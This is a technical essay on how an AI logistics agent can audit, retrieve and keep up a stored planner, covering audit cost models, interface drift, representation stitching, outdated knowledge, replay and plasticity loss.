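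In a scheduled audit, the agent loads the planner, gives it a sample of recent decisions and compares its choices with the policy's. This can catch mistakes that the policy makes with complete confidence, and opportunities that never appear in the performance figures. Each audit also tests whether the agent can still retrieve the planner. However, an audit uses computing resources even when nothing is wrong, and it can miss a problem that occurs between audits or affects too few decisions to appear in the sample. If the planner has no more information about the port than the policy, it may make the same choices.

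Requests from outside let the agent use what drivers, customers and port officials know. Justified requests use few resources, but people have to know the planner exists and have a way to ask for it. Somebody also has to decide who may ask, because a prankster could make the agent rent expensive hardware every night. People will miss errors that look normal to them, and each may assume somebody else has already reported an obvious one.

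### A port closure

Suppose a port closes. Trucks stop using the roads around it, so traffic there is unusually light. The routing policy has no input for whether the port is open, so it responds to the light traffic by sending more vans, which end up waiting at a locked gate. Every address, load and traffic reading is within the range of its training data, so its confidence stays high and the check for unfamiliar input doesn't detect a problem.

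The company loses $2,000 an hour until the agent detects the problem, and a closure lasts three weeks if nothing changes. The total loss is then about $1 million, as in the earlier model of one emergency. Closures happen once in ten years on average. An audit costs $120 for an hour of hardware and always detects a closure, because the agent gives the planner current port notices. If the agent runs an audit every *T* hours, and *T* is shorter than the closure, it detects the problem after an average of *T*/2 hours. The expected cost per year is:

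$120 × 8,760/*T* + 0.1 × $2,000 × *T*/2

| Audit interval | Average time before detection | Average loss per closure | Audit costs per year | Expected total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 12 hours | $24,000 | $43,800 | $46,200 |
| One week | 84 hours | $168,000 | $6,300 | $23,100 |
| One month | 330 hours | $660,000 | $1,400 | $67,400 |
| No audits | 504 hours | $1,008,000 | $0 | $100,800 |

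(In the last two rows, the time stops when the port reopens if the agent hasn't detected the closure by then.)

The best interval is about 102 hours, or a little over four days, with an expected total of $20,500 a year. The interval depends on the square root of the costs, so an audit four times as expensive would only double it.

An audit can miss the closure if it samples too few deliveries. If the closure affects 2% of deliveries and the planner checks 50 at random, the sample has a 64% chance of including an affected one. With weekly audits, the average time before detection then roughly doubles, from 84 hours to about 170. Checking 150 deliveries raises the chance to 95%.

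A driver would probably phone the office on the first day. If such reports always reached the agent within four days, scheduled audits at any interval would cost more than they saved in this example. Audits would be more useful for a mistake that nobody at the gate can see, such as a policy that keeps sending parcels through the wrong depot at a few extra dollars each.

### When harm comes before retrieval

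Some emergencies end before the planner can load. Horvitz and Breese give an example in which the value of an answer after *t* seconds of computation is 1 − *e*^(−*kt*), so the answer keeps improving but more and more slowly. Each second of delay costs *c*. Leaving out the small cost of working out when to stop, the net value is highest at:

*t* = ln(*k*/*c*)/*k*

With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04, the agent should think for 9.16 seconds, which gains it 0.23. If the penalty for delay, *c*, doubles to 0.08, it should think for 2.23 seconds, which gains it only 0.02. If *c* is at least as large as *k*, it should act at once.

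Retrieving the planner adds a delay before any thinking starts. In the first case, a delay of just under six seconds would cancel the whole gain, and in the second case, about a quarter of a second would. A stored planner that takes minutes to load is useless for decisions like these, however well the agent recognises the need for it.

For the logistics agent, the equivalent might be a van that is 90 seconds from a flooded underpass. The agent needs a safe default that works without the planner, such as stopping the van or sending it back the way it came. The default only has to be less harmful than carrying on. Suppose stopping all the vans costs $100 a minute, while leaving them on their routes causes $2,000 a minute in damage. If retrieving the planner takes ten minutes, stopping costs $1,000 and carrying on costs $20,000.

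The planner can help prepare these defaults during audits by working through floods and closures that haven't happened yet and writing rules for each. Those rules are heuristics too, so they may fail in a flood that the planner didn't cover. Some machines also can't safely wait for the planner. A delivery drone with four minutes of battery left has to land before a ten-minute retrieval finishes, so it needs a landing routine on board.

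## Changes in the software and representations around the planner

Even if the logistics agent recognises a port strike and loads its planner in time, the systems around it may have changed while the planner was stored. Interface drift is any change in the inputs, outputs, tools or software that the stored planner depends on.

### What the planner depends on

A separate neural network, the encoder, turns traffic reports and camera images into a list of numbers that the planner takes as input. The planner also needs a goal, a list of available actions and a world model's forecasts of what each action would lead to. It returns a plan in the format that the dispatch software accepts. All of this runs on particular libraries, drivers and processors.

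| What the planner depends on | Change during storage | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded observations | The new encoder's list is longer | Error |
| Encoded observations | The list has the same length, but the numbers mean different things | Wrong plans |
| World model | Travel times switch from minutes to seconds | Wrong plans |
| Goal description | Priority 1 used to mean least urgent and now means most urgent | Wrong plans |
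| Available actions | Command 7 used to hold a van and now sends it home | Wrong plans |
| Plan format | The dispatch software requires a new field for drivers' shifts | Error |
| Software | A library no longer includes a function the planner calls | Error |
| Hardware | New processors can't run the planner's compiled routines | Error |

An error is better than a misread input because the agent finds out at once that it has no working planner. The error message usually gives some idea of what to repair, and the vans can fall back on a safe default. A planner that misreads its inputs produces a plan that looks like any other. The agent can't rely on its heuristics to check that plan, because it retrieved the planner when they couldn't handle the strike.

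In the earlier model of one emergency, a failed retrieval costs only the $5,000 the agent spends on it. If one retrieval in ten instead produced a plan that doubled the $1 million loss, those bad plans would cost an average of $100,000 per emergency.

### Old code on new computers

There seem to be no large studies of stored planners, but several teams have tried to run code that scientists published with their papers. Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, collected 9,078 files written in the statistics language R from 2,109 packages in a Harvard archive. They tried each file in three versions of R and counted it as a success if it ran in any of them. Only 25% succeeded. After a program corrected common faults, such as paths to folders that existed only on the author's computer, the success rate rose to 40%. The paper's summary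 gives a failure rate of 56% after these corrections, but its results table implies 60%. These rates leave out about half the files, which ran out of time.

Drift may not have caused all of these failures, since some of the code may never have run anywhere but on its author's computer. Trisovic and colleagues couldn't establish whether older code failed more often than recent code, so their results don't show how quickly stored software stops working.

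Studies of Jupyter notebooks, which combine code, text and results in one document, have found similar problems. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025), Pimentel and colleagues analysed more than 1.4 million notebooks and found significant problems with reproducing their results. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2023) describes an attempt to run 15,817 notebooks. The required libraries failed to install for 34% of them, and many of the others stopped with errors. In *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026), only two of 19 notebooks ran fully and gave the expected results. Of the 15 that definitely failed, 11 lacked data files and four had problems with libraries. An incomplete archive was therefore a more common cause of failure than changes in software.

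Code that runs can also give different results. Trisovic and colleagues checked the output of three packages in which every file had run. One file's results differed from the original in some decimal places, possibly because a library was no longer available. R had printed a warning about the library, but the run still counted as a success.

### What containers and emulators preserve

A container packages a program with its libraries, settings and files so that it runs the same way on different computers. It uses the hardware and the core of the operating system of the computer it runs on, so a planner in a container still needs graphics processors and drivers that work with its old libraries.

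In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026), Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues automatically built containers for 443 old notebooks from 116 projects. The containers fixed the installation problems in 64 of 96 projects. But only 59 notebooks ran without an error, and only 15 reproduced every result. Missing modules and data files caused most of the remaining errors. Also, 114 notebooks used values such as random numbers or the current time, which can change the results between runs.

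A container that the agent saved along with its planner would probably do better, because it would hold the exact versions of Python and the libraries. Samuel and colleagues had to work out many of the required libraries from the code, often without version numbers, and they ran some very old notebooks on a much newer version of Python. But as they point out, no container can prevent dead links, expired access keys or the closure of a cloud service. If the logistics planner gets its distances from an online map service, the container would preserve only the code that requests them.

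An emulator goes further by imitating the old hardware in software, so even an old operating system can run on a new machine. This is slow, because the new processor may need many steps to imitate one step of the old one. Emulation works well for video games from the 1980s because modern computers are so much faster, but a planner that needs dozens of graphics processors would run too slowly. It would be more practical to keep the weights in a well-documented format and rewrite the program that runs them. Neural networks mostly repeat a few standard operations, such as multiplying matrices, so this is easier than rewriting most old software.

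A container or an emulator can keep the old software running correctly, but the planner would still misinterpret the output of a new encoder that doesn't match it.

### The same facts in different coordinates

Write *φ* for the encoder and *ψ* for the planner, so that the planner's answer to an observation *x* is *ψ*(*φ*(*x*)). Now multiply the encoder's output by a matrix *R* whose effect another matrix, *R*⁻¹, can undo, and have the planner undo it before doing anything else. The answer is the same for every observation:

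*ψ*(*R*⁻¹*Rφ*(*x*)) = *ψ*(*φ*(*x*))

Training that rewards only the answers rewards both of these versions equally, so two encoders that start from different random weights can learn the same facts but represent them in different coordinates.

Suppose the old encoder outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, with traffic first and flood risk second. For a nearly empty road under water, it outputs (0.1, 0.9). The new encoder puts flood risk first, so it outputs (0.9, 0.1). The old planner interprets this as heavy traffic on a dry road and sends a van. Both numbers are within their normal range, so nothing triggers an error. Real encoders output hundreds or thousands of numbers, each of which may combine several facts, so a programmer usually can't fix the mismatch by reordering the numbers.

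In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in a simple racing game. They split trained networks into an encoder, which processes the image, and a controller, which drives the car, then joined encoders and controllers from different networks (model stitching). Intact networks scored an average of 829. Stitched ones scored 175, even though the original networks' training differed only in the random seed.

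Mixing two models can also fail completely. Face-recognition systems compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network outputs for each photo. *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (Shen, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared an old model trained on half the people in a dataset with a new model trained on all of them. The old model recognised 77.9% of matching pairs when it processed both photos, but the figure fell to 0% when the new model processed one of them. In a test of recognising pedestrians, mixing the models reduced the score from 42.9 to 26.7. Partial failure like this could be more dangerous in a planner than complete failure, because some of its plans would still look sensible.

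### Keeping new encoders compatible

Shen and colleagues also trained new models to remain compatible with the old one. During training, a face model has a classifier that uses each embedding to identify the person. Their method, backward-compatible training, also tests the new embeddings on the old classifier, which stays fixed:

total error = error with the new classifier + *λ* × error with the old classifier

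A larger *λ* puts more weight on compatibility. The best compatible model recognised 80.6% of pairs when it processed one photo and the old model processed the other. When a single model processed both photos, the compatible model reached 85.6% and an unrestricted new model reached 87.0%, so compatibility slightly reduced the new model's own accuracy. *Darwinian Model Upgrades* (2022) reports a significant loss from the same method in image search.

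Compatibility can extend across several updates. When Shen and colleagues trained a third model to match only the second, its embeddings also worked with the first model's. But a seemingly small change, making every number in the new embedding zero or positive, reduced accuracy with the old model to 34.7%.

The logistics agent could do something similar by testing each new encoder on the old planner during training. Running a trillion-parameter planner for every test would take a lot of compute, so the agent might instead use a small frozen network that reads road conditions from the old coordinates. *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings* (2022) describes another approach, in which a small function converts the new embeddings to the old form. This approach continues to work after several updates.

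The agent can also prepare before it knows what will change. In *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems* (2021), Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues stored extra information about each image alongside its old embedding. A later program could use that information to convert the old embedding to the new model's form, and the new model needed no special training. They report significantly more accurate retrieval than with backward-compatible training.

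### Translators and shared coordinates

If nobody has kept the new encoder compatible, the agent can train a translator. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, collected pairs of observations that showed the same situation to two encoders. They used the pairs to fit a simple formula:

old coordinates ≈ *R* × new coordinates + *b*

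With this translator, stitched networks scored 822 in the racing game, about the same as intact ones. In a spacecraft-landing game, they scored only 19, compared with 221 for intact networks and −413 without a translator. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that small translation errors push the spacecraft off course until it crashes. Yet in both games the translated coordinates were very similar to the real ones, with average cosine similarities of roughly 0.92 to 0.99, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. The logistics agent should therefore judge a translator by the plans it leads to rather than by this similarity.

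The agent can get paired outputs by running both encoders on the same traffic reports and camera images. If it has deleted the old encoder, it needs saved observations and the old encoder's output for each. Five thousand one-megabyte observations would take up five gigabytes, which costs about 12 cents a month to store.

These pairs also have to include rare situations. Suppose the translator for the earlier two-number example learns only from dry days, when flood risk is always zero. The data shows where the new encoder puts traffic, but not how to translate flood risk. The simplest formula that fits ignores flood risk, so the translator turns the new encoder's (0.9, 0.1) into (0.1, 0). The old planner then treats a flooded road as dry and nearly empty. Tests on ordinary days would miss this error, which would appear in the kind of emergency for which the agent kept its planner.

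A different method avoids the need for a translator. In *R3L*, the networks describe each observation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference observations, called anchors:

*z* = (sim(*x*, *a*₁), sim(*x*, *a*₂), …, sim(*x*, *a*ₙ))

Here *x* is the encoded observation, the *a*s are the encoded anchors, and sim is the cosine of the angle between *x* and an anchor. Swapping traffic and flood risk leaves these angles unchanged, so both encoders would produce the same description, called a relative representation. Stitched networks that used it scored 781 in the racing game.

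The controller has to learn to read relative representations during training, so the agent would have to choose this method before training the planner. The method can also reduce performance. On a version of the game that required slow driving, ordinary intact networks scored 996, while intact networks with relative representations scored 624. Stitching reduced the score to 268.

### Moving a component to an upgraded model

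Some stored components are additions to a larger model, and they can stop working well when that model changes. An adapter, for example, is a small set of extra weights that tailors a language model to one task or user. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Heirloom*, trained adapters to predict which of 15 tags each of 19 people would give a film. With the adapters, the model was right 58.9% of the time.

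Chen and colleagues then replaced the underlying model with a version that had the same structure but more training. The old adapters loaded without an error, but accuracy fell to 51.6%, and 23% of the previously correct answers became wrong. Some of that is ordinary variation, because adapters they retrained on the original data also got 17% of those answers wrong. *ReLoRA* (2026) also reports that old adapters did worse on every updated version of a Llama model, and that how much worse depended on the kind of update.

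A larger upgrade can also change the model's structure. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) claims strong results from converting adapters between different families of models without training data. Chen and colleagues had much less success with another published conversion method, which they had to program themselves. The new model's accuracy was 8.9% with the converted adapter and 26.3% with no adapter.

Training a new adapter to imitate the old model's answers worked much better. Chen and colleagues ran the old model on saved film descriptions, recorded the probability it gave each tag, and trained the new adapter to match. Across three upgrades, average accuracy ranged from 0.3 points below the old model's to 1.9 points above it. The method required an old model that still ran, but not the users' original tags. One upgrade took 38 minutes on a phone.

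A planner is much larger than an adapter, and tagging films is a much easier test than handling a port strike. But the logistics agent should try to move its planner to a new interface while the old planner and encoder still run, so that it can compare the two versions on any number of problems.

### Three options for the logistics agent

Suppose the agent has retrained its encoder and the company has replaced its dispatch tools. If the agent archived the old planner with its encoder, world model and libraries, those parts still match each other. The remaining mismatches are where the old encoder reads traffic reports and where the planner issues dispatch commands. These are easier to fix because people can read the reports and commands. For example, a programmer can see that the new tools expect a street address where the old ones used a depot code. If the extra files take up 100 gigabytes,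 they cost $2.30 a month to store. However, the old encoder can't use new kinds of data, such as readings from flood sensors the city has installed since.

A translator would let the planner use the new encoder's output, perhaps including some of the information from those sensors. The translator would take up almost no space, but it may fail in rare situations, and the agent would still need a separate program to convert the plans for the new dispatch tools.

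The company could instead have defined a fixed interface before storing the planner. For each road, the interface might specify a travel time in minutes, a flood depth in centimetres and whether the road is open. Every later encoder would have to supply these values, and every later dispatch tool would have to accept the same kind of plan. Each message would carry a version number, so a planner built for version 2 would stop with an error if it received version 3. This would catch many mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed, but only if somebody changed the number whenever a value's meaning changed. The company would also have to maintain the interface through years when nobody used the planner, and the interface couldn't carry information that nobody had thought to include.

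At these prices, the agent should archive the whole stack and use a versioned format for its inputs and outputs. It should also save paired observations so that it can train a translator if the old encoder stops working or lacks information the planner needs.

### Test retrievals

The agent can reliably check whether the planner still works only by restoring and running it. Before storing the planner, the agent can save 200 problems with the planner's answers. In each test, it restores the planner, gives it the same problems and runs the resulting plans in a simulation of the current dispatch system. Rounding differences may change a few details, so the agent should compare how well the plans work rather than check whether they are identical.

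The test has to cover everything a real retrieval would involve. If the agent saves the problems in encoded form, a planner that can't read the current encoder's output will still pass. If it runs the test on a computer that still has the old libraries, it won't notice that the archive lacks them. Trisovic and colleagues recommend testing code in a clean environment for this reason. They also found that code ran most often when it came from the journals with the strictest sharing policies, including one that checks whether the code reproduces a paper's results, though those journals may also attract more careful authors. These tests won't reveal outdated facts inside the planner, because the saved answers are just as old.

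In the earlier model, the stored planner broke once every 35 months on average. Suppose the agent tests the planner every three months, each test uses two hours of hardware at $120 an hour, and each repair takes two weeks and costs $6,000. The tests cost $80 a month and the repairs average about $164 a month. Upkeep would therefore cost roughly $250 a month, far less than it was worth in that model, and would keep the planner working about 95% of the time. Without upkeep, the planner would work in only 22% of emergencies.

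If the agent discovers the same fault during a port closure that costs $2,000 an hour, the two-week repair adds $672,000 in losses. Frequent tests also make faults easier to find, because only a few things can have changed since the last successful test. If the planner becomes too expensive to repair, the agent can replace or delete it before an emergency, basing that decision on actual repair bills.

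## Outdated knowledge and lost training data

A restored planner that passes every test retrieval may still send vans over a bridge that the city demolished two years ago. Correcting it may require part of the original training data as well as the stored weights, because some methods of updating a neural network need both.

### Search procedures and knowledge

An agent that stores A* for ten years and then runs it on a current map will get current routes, because A* contains no facts about roads.

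Assumptions that a programmer wrote into the search can still go out of date. A* guarantees the fastest route only if its hint never overestimates the remaining travel time. Suppose the programmer calculated the hint by dividing the straight-line distance by 80 km/h, the top speed limit at the time. For a depot 40 km away, the hint is 30 minutes. If the limit later rises to 100 km/h, a straight road to the depot takes 24 minutes, and A* may fail to return that route because the hint overestimates its travel time. A programmer can fix this by finding the old speed limit in the code and changing that one number.

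In the logistics planner, search and knowledge share weights, so no single weight represents the bridge. The bridge may affect the planner's estimates of travel times, its choice of depot and its estimates of which districts are hard to reach. Training that corrects one of these may leave the others wrong, or may change how the planner compares plans.

The company could have avoided much of this by training the planner to read roads, prices and depots from a database. The agent would then revive the planner by connecting it to the current database. That would often take little extra work, since the routing policy's owners need an up-to-date map anyway. The weights would still hold general knowledge that changes slowly, such as how long it takes to unload a truck.

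### How quickly language models go out of date

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained small language models (411 million parameters) on web text from one year each and tested them on text from other years. They measured loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next token. Some years are harder to predict than others, so they subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year itself:

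excess loss = *L*(*s*, *t*) − *L*(*t*, *t*)

Here *s* is the year of the training text and *t* that of the test text. The excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the two years, and it grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older. A stored planner always faces conditions newer than its training data. In a related experiment, *Temporal Generalization* (2025) shows a widening gap between a model trained once, in January 2012, and one updated monthly.

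A model's loss is a poor guide to how many questions it would get wrong. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, generated 31,510 questions from daily news between 2020 and 2024 and tested eight models on them. Average accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 64.7% at the start of the period to 50.7% at the end, which is about chance. Some of that fall came from models refusing to answer, which counted as a mistake. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by about 4% a year before its knowledge cutoff (the date when its training data ends) and by almost 19% a year after it. These models are old, but *TiEBe* (2025) found a similar pattern in a partly newer group, whose recall was stable for world events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for events from 2023 to 2025.

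Other tests found no decline. *Test of Time* (2025) reports that eight leading models did as well on questions from after their cutoffs as on earlier ones, when a language model had written the questions from scientific papers. A decline that earlier work had found on a coding benchmark also disappeared when a language model reworded the questions without changing the solutions. Part of the measured decline may therefore come from models having seen older questions in their original wording. In *FOReCAst* (2025), accuracy at forecasting events was not clearly related to how long after the cutoff the events took place. Together, the results suggest that recall of facts goes out of date much faster than the ability to reason about a problem that comes with its facts. A stored planner may therefore stay useful, although none of these tests involved planning deliveries.

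The agent can't find out how old the planner's knowledge is by asking it. According to *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance for events after the second quarter of 2021, but its self-reports still indicated knowledge of events up to early 2023. The agent should store the cutoff date with the weights. It should also test the planner on recent problems before relying on it, because old scores predict current performance poorly. Thomas and colleagues found that, on a coding benchmark, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled when the latest available score was 12 months old instead of one month old.

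### Ways to update a revived planner

The quickest method is to put current facts in the planner's input without changing its weights. The agent needs only the facts relevant to the problem, such as port notices and a list of closed roads. When Dai and colleagues gave models the news article containing the answer, accuracy rose to around 90%. Most models still did worse on later articles, which the researchers attribute to outdated representations inside the networks.

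Facts that only provide background help less. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested a Claude Sonnet model on multiple-choice questions about research published after its cutoff. The model scored 0.72 without web search, 0.81 with it, and 0.70 when the search had a date limit. The unrestricted search presumably found some of the published answers. Old facts can even make a model perform worse. In Dai and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with outdated news articles than with none.

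The agent also has to choose which facts to supply. Five years of road changes might take up millions of tokens, which the planner would have to process again for every new plan. If the agent leaves out a change, the planner will probably rely on the older information in its weights.

Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, puts the new facts into the weights. It needs examples of current conditions but no old data. The drawback is that the network can forget what it learned before, which also happens to networks that stay in use. Smaller training steps limit this, but the agent then needs proportionally more of them. Training a small add-on to the weights doesn't necessarily reduce forgetting. In one experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a common add-on called LoRA learned less of the new material than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more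 of the old.

For larger changes, the company can continue the planner's original training on a large amount of new data, or start again from random weights.

| Method | Data it needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| New facts as input | Current facts about the problem | The agent has to choose the right facts every time |
| Fine-tuning | Examples of current conditions | The planner may lose old skills |
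| Continued training with replay | A large set of new data and a sample of the old | The old data may be gone |
| Retraining from scratch | All the old data that is still useful, and the new data | It costs the most and produces a different planner |

### Mixing old data with new

Replay means mixing some of the original training data into the new data, so that training also corrects any loss of old skills. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, tested how much old data this takes. They trained a 405-million-parameter model to a loss of 2.17 on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English text collection. They then trained it on another 200 billion tokens, mostly German. Old text replaced some of the German, so every version used the same amount of computation.

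| Share of old text | Amount of old text | Loss on the Pile | Loss on German |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2 billion tokens | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 10 billion tokens | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 25% | 50 billion tokens | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 100 billion tokens | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Retrained from scratch on both | 300 billion tokens | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Replaying 1% prevented about half of the forgetting and hardly affected how well the model learned German, while replaying 25% prevented nearly 90% of the forgetting. The company's roads and prices will change less than the training data did in the switch from English to German, so a milder test is closer to its case. When the new data was another, mostly English collection, the loss on the Pile rose to 2.44 without replay and to only 2.23 with 5% replay. Ibrahim and colleagues also matched the results of full retraining with a model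 of 10 billion parameters. They describe a much larger example from DeepSeek, which used 30% replay while training DeepSeek-V2 on 6 trillion more tokens. The model became much better at writing code and kept most of its ability with ordinary language.

Replay uses computation that could instead go toward a bigger model. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two options, using models of 99 million to 6 billion parameters that learned several languages in turn. Replaying 25% was a better use of computation than a bigger model, but raising the share to 50% was not. The agent may not have to fix a share in advance. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a method that selects old examples as the model starts to forget them, and this method did at least as well as fixed shares.

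A planner stored for years might need many updates. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on 114 successive monthly collections of web pages. The best version overall split each month's training evenly between new pages and pages from earlier months. It performed nearly as well as a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years, with 2.6 times less computation.

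Replay can also preserve outdated knowledge. In the same experiments, it improved answers about mathematics and NumPy, a programming library from long before the first collection, but worsened answers about PyTorch, a library released in 2016, because the old pages contained nothing about it. The logistics agent should therefore replay old planning problems that state their own roads and prices, and leave out old text that describes a now-demolished bridge as open.

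### How training data disappears

Li and colleagues mention that old data may expire and need removing, but they don't include the cost of this in their comparison. If a company licensed maps and traffic records for five years, it may have to delete them when the licence ends. Privacy law may also require it to delete personal data, such as the location histories of drivers who have left. It is a harder legal question whether the duty to delete extends to the planner's weights, which may still reflect what those records contained.

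If the company saved only a list of web addresses, some of the pages will have vanished and others will have changed. Dai and colleagues note that websites have also become more likely to block the programs that collect training data. The same collection project can also return different data later. Thomas and colleagues point out that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, widened its coverage in 2017. The number of distinct websites doubled in one dataset derived from it and tripled in two others.

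Even with every raw file, the company may also be unable to rebuild the training set if it has no record of how it filtered them. Li and colleagues, for example, had to decide whether to remove near-duplicate pages within each month or across all months. Removing them across months could discard a page on which only a few important facts had changed. If nobody wrote down such choices, a rebuilt dataset may contain a different mix of material, and the planner trained on it may have different strengths.

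### The size of the data and the weights

The size of a planner's training data relative to its weights is:

data size / weight size = (tokens per parameter × bytes per token) / bytes per parameter

For the logistics planner, 20 tokens per parameter at four bytes per token gives the earlier figure of 80 terabytes of data to one terabyte of weights. The ratio can be much higher for small models. According to Marek and colleagues, developers train some of them on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. A one-gigabyte model trained that heavily would have 240 terabytes of data.

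Storing the planner's data costs $1,840 a month at 2.3 cents per gigabyte, compared with $23 for the weights. In the earlier model of one emergency, this would add about $138,000 in today's money to the cost of storage. The value of keeping the planner would fall from $193,000 to about $55,000, unless the data made retrieval more likely to succeed. Archive storage, where files take hours to retrieve, typically costs about $1 per terabyte a month, so storing all the data there would cost about $80 a month.

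The company needs the full set of training data only to retrain from scratch. An update needs far less, because the amount of old data depends on the length of the update rather than that of the original training. If the company continues training for 100 billion tokens with 25% replay, it needs 25 billion old tokens, or 100 gigabytes, which cost $2.30 a month to store at the standard price.

### Substitutes for lost data

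A small sample of the original data is the simplest substitute, if the company saves it in time. The 1% replay in Ibrahim and colleagues' German experiment used less than 1% of the original text. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found little or no forgetting in robot-control models that replayed 1,000 stored examples, about 20% of the data. When the models replayed fewer examples, those with more general training beforehand forgot less. A longer update needs a larger sample, because the planner would otherwise see the same examples again and again. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that loss starts to rise after too many repetitions.

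A random sample could also miss the skills the agent kept the planner for. If one training example in 100,000 involves a port closure, a random sample of 50,000 has about a 60% chance of containing none. The company should add examples of rare emergencies to the sample.

If no old data is left, the planner can generate its own. Marek and colleagues trained a very small model on four tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and sorting digits. Without replay, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as it learned the next. To prevent this, they had a frozen copy of the model write examples of the earlier tasks before each new one. Training on these examples along with the new task eliminated the forgetting. The method worked almost as well when Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose original training data isn't public, learned a language for designing computer chips. Given only the marker that opens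 a document, the model wrote text resembling its training data, including the start of a medical abstract and some Python code.

The method suits a stored planner because the frozen copy can generate the examples after retrieval, so nobody has to prepare them in advance. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) points out that the method is slow because a language model generates text one token at a time. It also can't recover knowledge that the planner never absorbed or can't reproduce. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a network stores about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which for the logistics planner is at most 500 gigabytes. The planner probably can't reproduce most of the details in its 80 terabytes of training data, however well the data compress. Its examples will also contain its mistakes and outdated facts. If the company had to delete drivers' records, the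 planner might reproduce parts of them.

The fast routines that replaced the planner are another possible source of examples. The current agent has a year or more of recent logs, with up-to-date addresses and travel times. Training the planner to imitate the routing policy's choices on those deliveries (the reverse of the earlier distillation) could teach it current conditions. This would not protect the planner's general skill, because the policy lacks that skill. It might damage it by training the planner to answer every problem the way the policy does.

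An experiment by Marek and colleagues suggests a better use for the logs. They used public text in place of the Llama model's missing training data. When they trained the model to predict that text in the usual way, it forgot more than it did with no replay. When they trained it to match the original model's predictions on the same text, it forgot almost nothing. The agent could likewise take situations from its logs, have the frozen planner plan for each one, and train the updated planner to keep producing similar plans wherever the old ones are still good. The situations can come from any source, as long as the frozen planner produces the plans. The agent would also have to invent some unusual deliveries, because ordinary ones would exercise only a small part of the planner's ability.

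The agent's choice of situations seems to matter. Li and colleagues tried a method that also penalises a model for departing from its previous version's outputs, but the model forgot as much as one with no protection. The usual form of that method compares outputs only on new data, which may explain the difference.

If some of the original data survives, the agent can combine it with generated examples. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers mixed part of the base model's original data with examples generated by the unmodified base model. The generated examples included step-by-step reasoning, a skill the developers particularly wanted to keep.

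### Whether an old network can still learn

Even with the right data, a network may learn new material poorly, for example because it has little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter, and it could then learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, whatever they replayed. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as the logistics planner's, had room for both.

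The other reason is loss of plasticity, in which long training makes a network slower to learn new things, whether or not it forgets old ones. The best-known recent study is by Dohare and colleagues (2024). In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) write that in earlier experiments the effect tended to appear after long training on changing data, and sooner in smaller networks. Those experiments used simple image tasks, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for the effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters.

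The researchers trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a new copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. All the models eventually learned more slowly. The smallest got worse after the first cycle, and one with 83 million parameters only after the seventh. The changes were small, usually a percent or two. Three of the models also came to learn more slowly when all eight languages were mixed throughout training, so sudden changes in the data aren't necessary to cause the decline.

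From these results, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimated when the decline begins:

*T* = 0.000013 × *P*^0.8269

*P* is the number of parameters (excluding those that represent individual tokens) and *T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens. That roughly agrees with separate research, which found that models of about that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens. For the logistics planner's trillion parameters, it gives about 540 trillion tokens, far more than the 20 trillion in its training. But the planner is over 3,000 times larger than any model in the experiment, so the figure shows only that the planner is probably not close to the limit.

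A frozen copy of the planner will learn as easily after ten years on a disk as on the day the agent saved it, because plasticity depends on the weights and storage doesn't change them. Updates do affect plasticity, because each one adds training. The agent should therefore keep the original copy even after it has made an updated planner. If a later update goes badly and the agent has kept the data from each update, it can train the original on all the new data at once.

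## Changed goals between storage and retrieval

Even with working software and current facts, a restored planner may pursue a goal that the agent no longer has. The logistics agent stored its planner when its goal was to deliver parcels quickly. Suppose three years later the company has changed the goal to minimizing fuel use, or the agent has changed its own goal. Whether the planner is still useful depends partly on whether it takes its goal as an input or has one in its weights.

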